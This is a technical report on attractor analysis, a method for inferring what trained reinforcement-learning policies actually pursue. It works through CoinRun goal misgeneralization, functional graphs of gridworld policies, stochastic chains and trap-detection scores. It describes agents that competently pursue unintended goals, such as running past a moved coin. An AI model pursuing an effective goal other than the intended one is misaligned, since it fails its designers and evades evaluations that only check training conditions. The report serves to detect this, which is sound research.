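# Attractor analysis as a way to identify what trained reinforcement-learning policies pursue

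## What attractor analysis asks of a trained policy

Attractor analysis is a method for inferring what an artificial agent pursues from the states it settles into. The analyst starts the trained agent in many situations, pushes it off course, alters its surroundings, and records where it settles. The method applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts by trial and error and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns reward.

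The video game CoinRun shows why such a method is needed. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The agent learned to finish these levels competently, but it could have been heading for the coin, heading for the wall, or simply moving right, since all three led to the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it.

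### Reward, and what a policy makes of it

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In CoinRun, it covers the agent's position and speed, the layout of the level, and the positions of the enemies and the coin. An action is a move the agent can make. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to what just happened. The policy is the trained rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. In the work discussed here, it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase total reward.

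An agent acts in episodes, and the horizon is the largest number of steps an episode may last. In CoinRun as introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simpler task, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right through an 8-by-8 maze and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. The agent receives +1 for reaching a certain object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move, with a horizon of 200 steps. An agent that reaches the object on its tenth move totals 0.1, and one that never reaches it totals −20. The agent sees the maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image, so strictly speaking its policy maps observations, not states, to actions.

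The training objective is the reward that training pushes the policy to obtain. The effective goal is the outcome that the policy's behaviour is organised to bring about, regardless of what earned it reward in training; Langosco and colleagues call this the behavioural objective. The two can differ because the training algorithm uses only the rewards. On levels where the coin always lies at the far right, for example, a policy that runs right scores as well as one that looks for coins.

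The gap shows only off-distribution, in kinds of situations that training did not contain. There, an agent may get stuck or die, which is a capability failure, or it may competently pursue something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen reward, where the agent scores well by doing something nobody wanted. The CoinRun reward was the right one, and the misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on it, so checking the reward more carefully would not have caught the problem.

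### One policy and one environment make one map

Once training has stopped and the policy no longer changes, there is no free choice left in the system. Write T(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and π(s) for the action that the policy takes there. Then

f(s) = T(s, π(s))

gives the next state directly. This is the closed-loop map. The loop is closed in the engineer's sense that each action changes the state and the new state settles the next action. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, take this as their starting point: policy and environment together form a dynamical system in which the present state alone determines the next one. Applying f again and again, written fᵗ(s) for t steps, traces out everything the agent will do from s.

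The formula assumes that neither the environment nor the policy behaves randomly. Many policies, however, choose actions at random, using learned probabilities. An analyst can then take the most probable action every time, or run the policy repeatedly and use the observed frequencies. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, gets a deterministic map by switching off exploration (the random moves that help an agent learn) and breaking ties between actions with a fixed rule.

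A simple thermostat illustrates the remaining terms. It switches a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The room warms by one degree each minute the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off. The state is the temperature together with whether the heater is on or off. From (20, on) the room goes to (21, off), then (20, off), then (19, on), and back to (20, on). A room that starts at 12 degrees or at 30 enters the same cycle within minutes.

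That round is a cycle, a sequence of states that f repeats for ever. A fixed point is the special case of a single state with f(s) = s; a better heater that held exactly 20 degrees would have one. An attractor is a state, cycle or set of states into which the system settles from a surrounding region, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end there:

B(A) = {s : fᵗ(s) is in A for some t ≥ 0}.

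In continuous systems, the state may approach A without ever reaching it, and the definition has to allow for that. Usage also varies slightly. Dash, who works with finite grids, counts every fixed point and every cycle as an attractor, even those that no other state leads into.

One complication is that episodes end, and f needs a value even in states where play stops. Dash treats the goal as absorbing, so f(g) = g for a goal state g. This convention is convenient, but it means the environment's rules, rather than the policy, keep the agent at the goal. Applying the same convention to CoinRun makes deaths produce fixed points too. An agent that reliably falls into the same pit then has an attractor there, even though we wouldn't call the pit its goal.

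The finite horizon also complicates the analysis, because a basin describes where the system eventually ends up, while an evaluation stops after H steps. Dash therefore separates the goal's basin from the set of states that reach the goal within H steps. The main experiments use an open 8-by-8 grid with H = 16, where crossing between opposite corners takes at least 14 moves. A policy that takes four extra moves counts as having failed, even though its starting corner lies in the goal's basin.

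### Moving the agent and changing its surroundings

An analyst can disturb such a system in two ways. A state perturbation moves the agent to another state without changing the environment. The map f stays the same, so enough state perturbations show how far each basin extends. An environment perturbation changes the environment, for example by shifting an object or opening a wall. This replaces f with another map, and the analyst can then check whether the attractor has moved and, if so, which feature of the environment it moved with.

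In the heated room, a gust of cold air is a state perturbation. The temperature drops and then recovers, which shows that the usual cycle has a wide basin. A warm lamp fixed beside the thermostat makes the sensor read too high, so the heater stays off for longer and the room settles at a lower temperature than before. This shows that the system holds the temperature of the sensor near 20 degrees. Under ordinary conditions the room is at the same temperature as the sensor, so cold gusts alone could not have revealed the difference.

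CoinRun has the same structure. An agent placed halfway along an ordinary training level will presumably run to the right-hand end, as it would from the start. That would be evidence of a broad basin, but it wouldn't show whether the policy pursues the coin, the wall or rightward movement, because all three predict the same endpoint. Each is a candidate goal, a hypothesis about the effective goal that predicts where the policy will end up in each environment. Only an environment in which their predictions differ can distinguish them.

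Langosco and colleagues compare the two disturbances in a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Their example is a policy that solves a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. If the goal moves and the policy reliably goes to the old location, it has misgeneralized its goal. If the start moves and the policy gets stuck because it memorized one route, its capability has failed. A robust policy reaches the goal in both cases. An analyst who moved only the start would mistake the misgeneralizing policy for the robust one, since it still reaches the goal in its usual place. Moving only the goal would show that both faulty policies fail but might not distinguish them, because a policy that replays its memorized route can also end up at the old location.

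It may seem odd that moving a coin should change f, since the agent still runs and jumps exactly as before. The reason lies in the observations. In an environment e the map is really

fₑ(s) = Tₑ(s, π(oₑ(s))),

where oₑ(s) is what the agent observes in state s. A new wall alters Tₑ, and usually the view too. A moved coin need alter only the view, yet the policy may now act differently in every square from which the coin is visible, or used to be. One trained policy thus yields a whole family of closed-loop maps, one for each environment. Dash's agents, which receive a goal as part of their input, likewise have a separate map for each goal.

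The boundary between state and environment is partly a matter of convention. In the gridworld of Langosco and colleagues, the state includes the coordinates of both the agent and the goal, so moving the goal changes the state. In this report, whatever the designer sets for the whole episode, such as walls and the position of a coin, counts as environment. Either choice works as long as the analyst makes it beforehand and sticks to it.

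Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from behaviour, have found that an observer who can design environments and watch an agent in them can in principle identify its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that this result assumes full observability, an agent that maximises utility optimally, and perfect generalisation to new environments. One cannot take such generalisation for granted in a trained network.

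### From feedback to optimizing systems

The idea that a goal is something a system returns to is much older than reinforcement learning. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study both machines and animals through their inputs and outputs, ignoring their internal workings. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly motion isn't directed towards any particular final condition. The mechanism they had in mind was negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects the movement. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's work on a device for predicting the flight of enemy aircraft, and according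 to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it was central to the founding of cybernetics.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also noticed that a machine can pursue a goal without reaching it. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and overshoot further the other way, swinging in ever wider arcs until it misses the light, even though feedback from the light directs it throughout. So a system may have been aiming at a place even if it has no attractor there.

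Gerd Sommerhoff made the idea more exact in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and called it directive correlation. For example, when a gun tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's course at one moment influences both where the aircraft will be shortly afterwards and, through the tracking, where the gun will point. The two are directively correlated towards a hit if they match over a whole range of possible courses that require different aims. A single hit doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show what the gun would have done if the aircraft had flown differently. Environment perturbations are based on the same reasoning.

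The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a view of this kind in the 1970s. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Nagel held that goal-directed systems show plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence means that it keeps to its goal despite outside disturbances because internal changes compensate for them. Nagel added a further condition, taken from Sommerhoff, to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, a case that is a problem for every attempt to infer goals from attractors. More recently, Heylighen (2022) argues in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* that a goal is a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", roughly one that a system can stay in only with a continuing supply of energy, and that plasticity, persistence and negative feedback all follow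 from this.

The version best known in discussions of AI comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what is optimized, just as the closed-loop map covers both policy and environment. The basin has to be larger than the target set because otherwise a bottle cap would qualify for keeping water in a bottle that already contained it.

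Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², moving its estimate x a little way downhill at each pass. With Flint's step size of 0.001, each pass turns x into x(1.008 − 0.004x²). If x starts at 1, it rises to √2, and if it is then overwritten with 5, it comes back down to √2. But if x is overwritten with −1, the program settles at −√2, which contradicts Flint's claim that the basin is every number the variable can hold. At 0, x stays put because the slope is zero, but the slightest nudge sends it towards one of the roots. Zero is therefore a fixed point but not an attractor, and it marks the border between two basins.

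### When a disturbance is only another starting point

Flint's definition requires both a basin and persistence under perturbation. According to a review of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the second requirement is redundant. Suppose that a disturbance at some step replaces the current state with s′. The system then passes through f(s′), f²(s′) and so on, exactly as if it had started at s′, so it ends in the same attractor if and only if s′ lies in the basin. For example, overwriting the estimate with 5 has the same effect as starting the program at 5. By this argument, Nagel's persistence also reduces to plasticity for disturbances of the state.

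The argument holds only if s′ is the full state. In the heated room, the temperature alone is not the full state, because a reading of 20 degrees is followed by 21 if the heater is on and 19 if it is off. A policy's memory can also be part of the state. In a recurrent network, for instance, internal activity from one step feeds into the next. An agent moved to a new square in the middle of an episode keeps its memory, whereas an agent that starts a new episode on that square has a blank one. The two runs may end in different places because they start with different memories, even though they start from the same position. The agents of Langosco and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their networks are feedforward and keep no memory between steps. The time step can matter as well, since a disturbance at step 150 of 200 leaves only 50 steps for recovery.

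The equivalence also covers only a disturbance that happens once and then stops. A series of small pushes, each harmless alone, can move a system out of its basin. A further limit is that the equivalence covers only disturbances of the state. Flint counts the whole physical configuration as the state, so a new wall or a flipped bit in a robot's memory is a change of state. Attractor analysis keeps the policy fixed and treats walls and coins as part of the environment, so a new wall means a new map, and the old basins imply nothing about it. This matters because, according to the same review, an agent in the full sense can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Trying a policy in only one environment cannot test for that ability, however many starting points are used.

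In outline, an analysis runs as follows:

1. Fix the policy, decide what belongs to the state (memory included) and what to the environment, and choose how to treat random actions.
2. List the candidate goals and work out where each of them predicts that the policy will end up.
3. Run the policy from many states in an unchanged environment, and record the attractors and their basins.
4. Change the environment so that the candidates predict different endpoints, run the policy again, and see which candidate the attractors follow.
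5. Check whether the policy works to reach those attractors or merely gets stuck, dies or drifts there.
6. Report the finding together with the starting states, environments and horizon that it covers.

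## Mapping every attractor when the states can be listed

When an environment has few enough states to list, attractor analysis needs no sampling. The analyst computes each state's successor under the closed-loop map f, and the full list of successors determines every attractor and basin. The result is exact, but only for that policy in that environment.

### From successors to basins

The procedure needs a deterministic policy and a finite set of states S.

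1. For each state s, look up the policy's action and record the successor f(s).
2. Draw an arrow from s to f(s). The drawing is a functional graph, which means that exactly one arrow leaves each state, though any number may arrive.
3. Start at a state that has no label yet and follow the arrows until they lead to a state already visited on this walk, or to a state with a label from an earlier walk.
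4. If the walk has met itself, the states from the first visit up to the second form a cycle. The cycle is a new attractor, and every state on the walk gets its label. If the walk has run into a labelled state, all its states take that label.
5. Continue until every state has a label. States with the same label form one basin.

Each state gets its label only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states.

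The procedure always works because S is finite. The sequence s, f(s), f²(s), … must therefore repeat a state, say fⁱ(s) = fʲ(s) with i < j. Each state has only one successor, so the path then repeats the states from fⁱ(s) to fʲ⁻¹(s) forever. Every path thus enters a cycle, and it can't leave because that would require a state with two outgoing arrows. So each state lies in exactly one basin. This is textbook mathematics, and Dash presents only its application to trained goal-seeking policies as new.

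### A corridor of six cells

For example, suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, and the designer wants the agent to reach cell 6. Under its policy, the agent steps right in every cell except cell 3, where it steps left. In cell 6 it pushes against the end wall and stays there.

| Cell | Next cell | Attractor reached | Steps to cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {2, 3} | never arrives |
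| 2 | 3 | {2, 3} | never arrives |
| 3 | 2 | {2, 3} | never arrives |
| 4 | 5 | {6} | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | {6} | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | {6} | 0 |

There are two attractors, the cycle {2, 3} and the fixed point {6}, and each has half the states in its basin. Of the five starting cells other than the goal, only 4 and 5 lead to it, so the success rate is 0.4.

Dash defines three measures that describe such a graph more fully. Local goal support is the share of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps directly into the goal. Cell 6 has one neighbour, cell 5, and the policy does step from it into the goal, so support is 1. The largest competing basin is the share of all states that the biggest attractor other than the goal captures, here 0.5. Fragmentation is

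Frag = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of states in each basin and the sum runs over all attractors. It equals the chance that two states, picked independently at random, end up in different attractors. For the corridor it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

The example also shows that a single action can greatly change the size of a basin. If the policy stepped right in cell 3 as well, all six cells would lead to the goal, so one action out of six halves the goal's basin. Local goal support is 1 either way, because it depends only on what happens next to the goal.

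### Where trained gridworld policies end up

Dash's agents learn to reach any grid cell they are given as a goal. Their network takes the coordinates of the agent and the goal and estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays put if it tries to move into a wall. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

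Dash trained policies under five conditions. Three used an open 8-by-8 grid and differed in training. The main one used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The second used Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts estimates towards the total reward received in the episode. The third used temporal-difference learning but placed 70 per cent of the training goals at the edge of the grid. The other two conditions used an open 12-by-12 grid and an 8-by-8 grid whose walls left only a narrow passage, both with a horizon of 24 steps instead of the 16 used in the first three. In each condition, Dash trained 20 policies from different random seeds, for 500 episodes each, and then ran every policy from every start to every goal.

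In the main condition, the agents reached the goal from 44 per cent of starts on average, but individual policies ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Success varied even more between goals within a single policy. One policy reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start. When the goal was at (4, 3), one cell away diagonally, most states led into a cycle in the upper part of the grid. When the goal was at (7, 3), the policy did not reach it from any start.

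The unintended attractors come from the way these agents choose their moves. From each cell, the agent moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest network estimate, or stays put if a wall blocks its move and its own cell's estimate is higher. If it is caught in a loop and steps from a to b to c, then c's estimate must be at least as high as a's, because the agent could have gone back to a from b. The same holds for any two cells two steps apart in the loop, and since the loop returns to its start, these estimates can't rise either. So a and c have equal estimates and, barring exact ties, are the same cell. Every such loop therefore consists of two adjacent cells, and the one with the higher estimate is a local peak, a cell that none of its neighbours exceeds. A fixed point away from the goal must also be a local peak, and it must lie beside a wall, because the agent can stay put only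 there.

In the corridor, estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for cells 1 to 6 would produce the arrows in the table, with a false peak at cell 2. Such peaks arise easily because small errors can reverse an arrow. Dash discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, so for a policy that always took the shortest route, cells one step nearer the goal and one step further away would differ in value by only about 2 per cent, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the arrow.

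### Predicting failure from the goal's neighbours

If local goal support is zero, an agent that starts outside the goal can't reach it, however long the episode lasts. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter the goal from a neighbouring cell, and zero support means the policy doesn't step into the goal from any of them.

Support above zero guarantees only that at least one start succeeds, and even with full support most starts can fail, as they do in the corridor. Weak support still predicts failure well. Dash counts a goal as failed if fewer than a quarter of starts reach it, and tests the rule that goals with support of 0.5 or less will fail. In the main condition, the rule has a precision of 0.921 (the share of predicted failures that are correct) and a recall of 0.929 (the share of actual failures that it catches). A stricter rule that flags only goals with zero support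 is never wrong, as the proof guarantees, but catches only 17 per cent of failures. Measuring support requires the policy's action in at most four cells per goal, whereas a full evaluation of one goal on the open 8-by-8 grid takes 63 runs.

These scores are less impressive when failure is common. Dash's figures imply that about 52 per cent of goals fail in the main condition, so predicting failure for every goal would give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.68, well below the rule's 0.925. On the 12-by-12 grid, about 78 per cent of goals fail, so the same prediction would score 0.88, close to the rule's 0.921. A more reassuring measure, because it doesn't depend on the failure rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed goal has less support than a randomly chosen goal that didn't fail, with ties counting half. Within single policies, this chance averages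 0.965 in the main condition and 0.950 on the larger grid.

Some goals fail, or nearly fail, despite full support. Across the five conditions, Dash found 322 cases in which the policy enters an interior goal from all four neighbours but reaches it from fewer than three quarters of starts. In the 34 such cases from the main condition, the average success rate was 0.587, and the largest competing basin covered about a third of the grid. Explaining these low success rates requires the complete graph.

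### Four kinds of graph

Each combination of a trained policy and a goal produces one graph, which makes 7,760 graphs in all. Dash sorts them by fixed thresholds:

| Regime | Condition | Share of graphs | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | Goal's basin holds at least 75% of states | 17.4% | 0.944 |
| Competitor-dominated | Largest competing basin holds at least 50% and exceeds the goal's | 54.1% | 0.073 |
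| Fragmented | Fragmentation at least 0.3, goal's basin below 75%, largest competitor below 50% | 24.5% | 0.244 |
| Partial or contested | All other graphs | 4.0% | 0.554 |

The corridor would count as partial or contested, because its competing basin equals the goal's without exceeding it.

The totals depend heavily on the mix of conditions. The 12-by-12 grid has 144 possible goals, so it supplies 37 per cent of all the graphs, but only 9.6 per cent of its graphs are goal-dominant, compared with 34.1 per cent in the main condition. Training also affects the results. Monte Carlo learning on the same 8-by-8 grid as the main condition produced 5.7 per cent goal-dominant graphs and 42.3 per cent fragmented ones, while the main condition produced 9.4 per cent fragmented graphs. Training more often on edge goals hardly changed the goal-dominant share, which was 35.2 per cent.

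These proportions come from small networks trained briefly, with a single round of updates per episode, so we can't infer from them how often competing attractors would appear in well-trained policies. The method of finding the attractors, however, applies to any finite deterministic world.

### An attractor by decree and a goal known beforehand

Dash treats the goal as absorbing, so every goal is an attractor before the analysis begins. In about 950 of the 7,760 graphs, local support is zero and no other cell leads to the goal. The goal is still listed as an attractor in these graphs, with a basin of one cell, but only because it is treated as absorbing.

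Without the convention, an agent at a goal in the interior of an open grid would have to step off it, since the agents have no action for standing still. If local support were full, the agent would come straight back, and the attractor would be a two-cell cycle containing the goal. If support were partial, the agent might step onto a cell from which the arrows lead elsewhere, and the goal might not be an attractor. Training gives the agent no practice at choosing which way to step off the goal, because every episode ends when it gets there.

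A more basic limit is that Dash already knows which cell each agent ought to reach and diagnoses why it doesn't get there. An analyst trying to discover an unknown effective goal has no such label. Without it, the corridor is a graph with two attractors and equal basins, and nothing in the graph identifies either as what the policy pursues. Choosing the attractor with the largest basin wouldn't solve the problem, because in the 54.1 per cent of graphs that a competitor dominates, the analyst would pick a place other than the one the agent was meant to reach. The analyst would then need further evidence to decide whether that place is a goal or just somewhere a poorly trained policy gets stuck.

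### When actions are random

A policy that picks its actions at random may move from one state to several others. The map f gives way to a table of probabilities,

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions a, π(a | s) is the chance that the policy chooses a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a then leads to s′. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends at random on the present state alone.

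Closed recurrent classes now take the place of cycles. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) defines a set of states as closed if a process that starts in it stays in it with probability one. A closed recurrent class is a closed set in which every state can be reached from every other. States outside all such classes are transient, meaning the process eventually leaves them for good. A deterministic cycle is the special case in which the process visits the states of the class in a fixed order. In *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients*, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) show how to keep this order visible in the general case, where the usual long-run averages would obscure it.

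Basins may now overlap. Research on Boolean networks, which model genes as switches that turn one another on and off, distinguishes weak from strong basins, as in *Parallel One-Step Control of Parametrised Boolean Networks* (2020). A state is in an attractor's weak basin if it can lead there, and in its strong basin if it can lead to no other attractor. If Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states and R holds those of moving from a transient state into each class, with one column per class, then the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹R gives the exact probability of ending in each class from each transient state.

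For many trained policies, however, the classes contain no information about the policy. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, use the known result that if a policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, the environment alone determines which states are recurrent and which are transient. They point out that deep reinforcement learning with a softmax output layer, the usual way of turning a network's outputs into action probabilities, searches only among such policies.

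Suppose the corridor policy takes the opposite step 1 per cent of the time and episodes end at cell 6. The cycle {2, 3} is no longer closed, because an agent in cell 3 sometimes steps into cell 4. The only closed class is {6}, and the agent eventually reaches it with certainty from every cell. The same would be true of a policy that usually went left in every cell. Yet an agent that starts in cell 3 takes about 205 steps on average to reach cell 6 and has only about a 7 per cent chance of getting there within 16 steps. The cycle is still a trap in practice, so the analyst has to ask how long the process stays in a set of states as well as whether it can ever leave.

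Taking the most probable action in every state makes the map deterministic again, but it can change the result completely. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) built the exact Markov chains of trained policies and compared them with this shortcut. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall while objects fall, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy that sampled its actions collided with probability 1. The two methods agreed in the other two games they tested.

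The exact chain takes more computation. For Crazy Climber it had 40,960 states and took 22 minutes, compared with 8,192 states and about two and a half minutes for the shortcut. Another game, with one agent and two moving obstacles on a small grid, had 15,625 states, or 25 × 25 × 25. Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Gross and Spieker's approach also requires discrete states and a policy without memory.

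Listing only the states that the policy can reach from a given start saves effort. Gross and Spieker do this, as does *COOL-MC* (2026) for a policy that manages a stock of blood platelets. This suits a safety check on ordinary operation, but it can miss some attractors. In the deterministic corridor, a list starting from cell 4 would contain only cells 4, 5 and 6 and would miss the cycle {2, 3}.

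### What basin size predicts under noise

Randomness can also come from outside the policy, as rare disturbances of the state. Basin size alone then doesn't determine how much time the system spends in each attractor. Min, Choi and Laubenbacher (2025), in *Dynamics of attractor transitions in Boolean networks under noise*, first find the attractors of the undisturbed network. They then flip each switch once in every state of every attractor and record which attractor the network settles into. The resulting transition probabilities predict how much time the network spends in each attractor when flips occur at random. In simulations of networks with 20 switches, the correlation between predicted and measured times exceeded 0.99. Basin size alone predicted these times correctly only for a different kind of noise, which resets all the switches at random.

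The deterministic corridor shows the same difference. Suppose a rare disturbance shifts the agent by one cell. From the cycle {2, 3}, three of the four possible shifts leave the agent in the same basin, and the fourth, from cell 3 to cell 4, sends it to the goal. From cell 6, the only possible shift is to cell 5, and the agent comes back. Over many disturbances, the agent ends up at cell 6 and stays near it, even though the two basins are the same size. If the disturbances instead put the agent in a random cell, it would divide its time about equally between the two attractors. A report of basin sizes should therefore state what kind of disturbance the sizes are meant to represent.

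### When the clock runs out

Dash's failures come from capture by other attractors, not from slow arrivals at the goal. The success rates count only arrivals within the horizon, but practically every state in the goal's basin reached the goal in time. In every condition, the average share of states in that basin exceeds the average success rate by almost exactly the amount that comes from counting the goal cell itself.

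The horizon causes a deeper problem if the policy can observe the time. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that in a task of fixed length, a policy may depend on the time step as well as the state. The analyst can restore a single map by treating each pair of state and time step as a separate state. But the time step always increases, so no pair recurs within an episode and the expanded graph has no cycles until the episode ends.

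Leaving the clock out of the state would create false attractors for a policy that uses the remaining time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a gridworld agent that receives the remaining time as an input and learns to stay in place when it can no longer reach a goal. Late in an episode, a cell may look like a fixed point even though the same agent would leave it for a goal if it had more time. Dash's networks receive only the two sets of coordinates, so their maps are the same at every step.

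## Estimating attractors when the states cannot be listed

A pendulum's angle and speed can take any value within a range, so the analyst can't list its states and has to estimate the attractors from a limited number of runs. One way is to start many runs and count how many are in each part of the state space after a fixed time. Another is to divide the state space into cells and work out which cells lead to which. For robots with dozens of state variables, researchers first train a neural network to compress the state. These procedures rely on assumptions that exact enumeration doesn't need, and each can report attractors that don't exist or miss some that do.

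### Counting where runs end

Nasir and Zenati start many runs from random positions, stop each after T steps, and plot a histogram of the final states. The peaks are the estimated attractors. The procedure needs only a simulator in which the analyst can choose the starting state.

Alongside the histogram, they compute the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring states move apart. Take a state s₀ and another very close to it, run both for T steps, and compare the final gap with the initial one. The exponent is the average growth rate of the gap per step, in the direction in which it grows most:

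σ(s₀) = (1/T) ln √λmax(JᵀJ).

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the state after T steps with respect to s₀, and √λmax(JᵀJ) is the largest factor by which J stretches any small displacement of s₀. A positive exponent means nearby starting states move apart, and a negative one means they converge. On a grid, the smallest displacement is one cell, so the calculation compares each cell with its neighbours.

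In the six-cell corridor of the previous section, with T = 16, an agent that starts in cell 3 is back in cell 3 after 16 steps, while one that starts in cell 4 is in cell 6. The gap has grown from one cell to three, so the exponent at cell 3 is ln 3 / 16, or about 0.07. Agents that start in cells 1 and 2 are still one cell apart, which gives an exponent of 0, and agents that start in cells 4 and 5 end up together. The exponent is therefore highest at the border between the two basins.

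Nasir and Zenati look for such borders around obstacles. In their simplest gridworld, which has a single wall, the average exponent in the cells next to the wall rose from 0.004 before training to about 0.10 after 1,200 training episodes. They take this as a sign that the policy keeps away from the wall. But a high exponent shows only that agents starting close together end up far apart, which would also happen at a border between the goal's basin and a trap's basin.

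The histogram is needed to locate attractors because the exponent locates only borders. Using the exponent to locate attractors would require running the system backwards, which is generally impossible with a trained policy because several states can lead to the same successor.

### Peaks that runs only pass through

To summarise a histogram in one number, Nasir and Zenati define the aggregated spurious attractor strength, or ASAS. Let h(p) be the height of the histogram at p, and let h_goal be its greatest height inside the goal region. The analyst finds the local peaks outside the goal, discards those lower than a chosen fraction of h_goal, and computes

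ASAS = Σ h(p) / h_goal.

If 200 runs end at the goal's highest point and two outside peaks have heights of 120 and 80, ASAS is 1.

The histogram is a snapshot, however. After T steps, some runs that began far from the goal are still on their way, and if the policy sends them along a shared route, they bunch together and form a peak. The temporally-aware version of the score, TASAS, tests for this by starting new runs at each peak. If E(p) is the share of these runs that reach the goal within a set time,

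TASAS = Σ h(p)(1 − E(p)) / h_goal.

If every run from the peak of 120 reaches the goal and none from the peak of 80 does, TASAS is 0.4. In a deterministic gridworld, all runs from one cell take the same path, so a peak counts either fully or not at all.

The difference between the scores matters most in a gridworld with a U-shaped trap, where the agent has to take an indirect route to the goal:

| Training episodes | ASAS | TASAS |
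|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5876 | 82.5876 |
| 150 | 1.2938 | 1.2938 |
| 750 | 1.9835 | 1.9835 |
| 1,200 | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |

At 150 and 750 episodes, ASAS and TASAS were equal, so no run from any of the peaks reached the goal in the time allowed. By 1,200 episodes, TASAS had fallen to 0.0727, and about 94 per cent of the total peak height belonged to places that the agent passes through on its way to the goal. ASAS was hardly lower than at 150 episodes, which on its own would suggest that the policy had barely improved.

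The remaining 0.0727 is harder to interpret. Nasir and Zenati state that any TASAS above zero confirms at least one real trap, but they don't apply this rule consistently. They interpret a final score of 0.0550 in a gridworld with scattered blocks as a minor but persistent trap, yet take a score of 0.0544 in the single-wall gridworld as proof that no persistent traps exist. Under their rule, all three policies still have at least one real trap.

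Both scores add up the heights of single peaks and ignore the surrounding area, so they don't measure the size of a basin. A trap that holds its runs in one cell scores higher than one that holds just as many in a long cycle. Both scores also require the analyst to know where the designer's goal is. An analyst looking for an unknown effective goal can still use the histogram, and can adapt the second test by starting runs at a peak and measuring what share are still near it much later.

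### A slice through the lunar lander

Nasir and Zenati also applied the scores to policies others had trained for standard control tasks. In one task, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in another, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Each system has two state variables, so a flat histogram can cover the whole state space. Both policies scored 0 on ASAS and TASAS.

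The third task was LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The analysis varied only two of the eight state variables, the horizontal and vertical position, and set the speeds, tilt and leg contacts to zero. The policy scored 3.9038 on both measures. The heights of the peaks outside the goal added up to almost four times the height of the goal's peak, and no new run started from those peaks reached the goal. Nasir and Zenati call the policy "demonstrably unsafe".

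That conclusion is too strong to draw from a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional space. A lander that starts at rest in mid-air immediately begins to move and leaves the slice. A histogram of positions then groups landers that have different speeds and tilts and may go on to different places. If the new runs from a peak again start at rest, they don't continue the runs that produced the peak. The scores show that something goes wrong from these starts, but not how often the lander would get stuck in ordinary flight.

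### Dividing the space into cells

Random starts can also miss a small basin altogether. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, cover the whole space instead, by turning the continuous system into a finite graph:

1. Divide the state space into equal cells.
2. Simulate a short run, of duration τ, from every corner of every cell.
3. Draw a ball around each end point, large enough to allow for the states between the corners, and draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that one of its balls touches.
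4. Find the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of cells in which arrows lead from each cell to every other. Collapse each group into one node, and keep the nodes in which a run could stay. These form the Morse graph.
5. Read off the attractors from the nodes that have no arrows to other nodes. A cell belongs to an attractor's basin if every path from it leads to that attractor and to no other.

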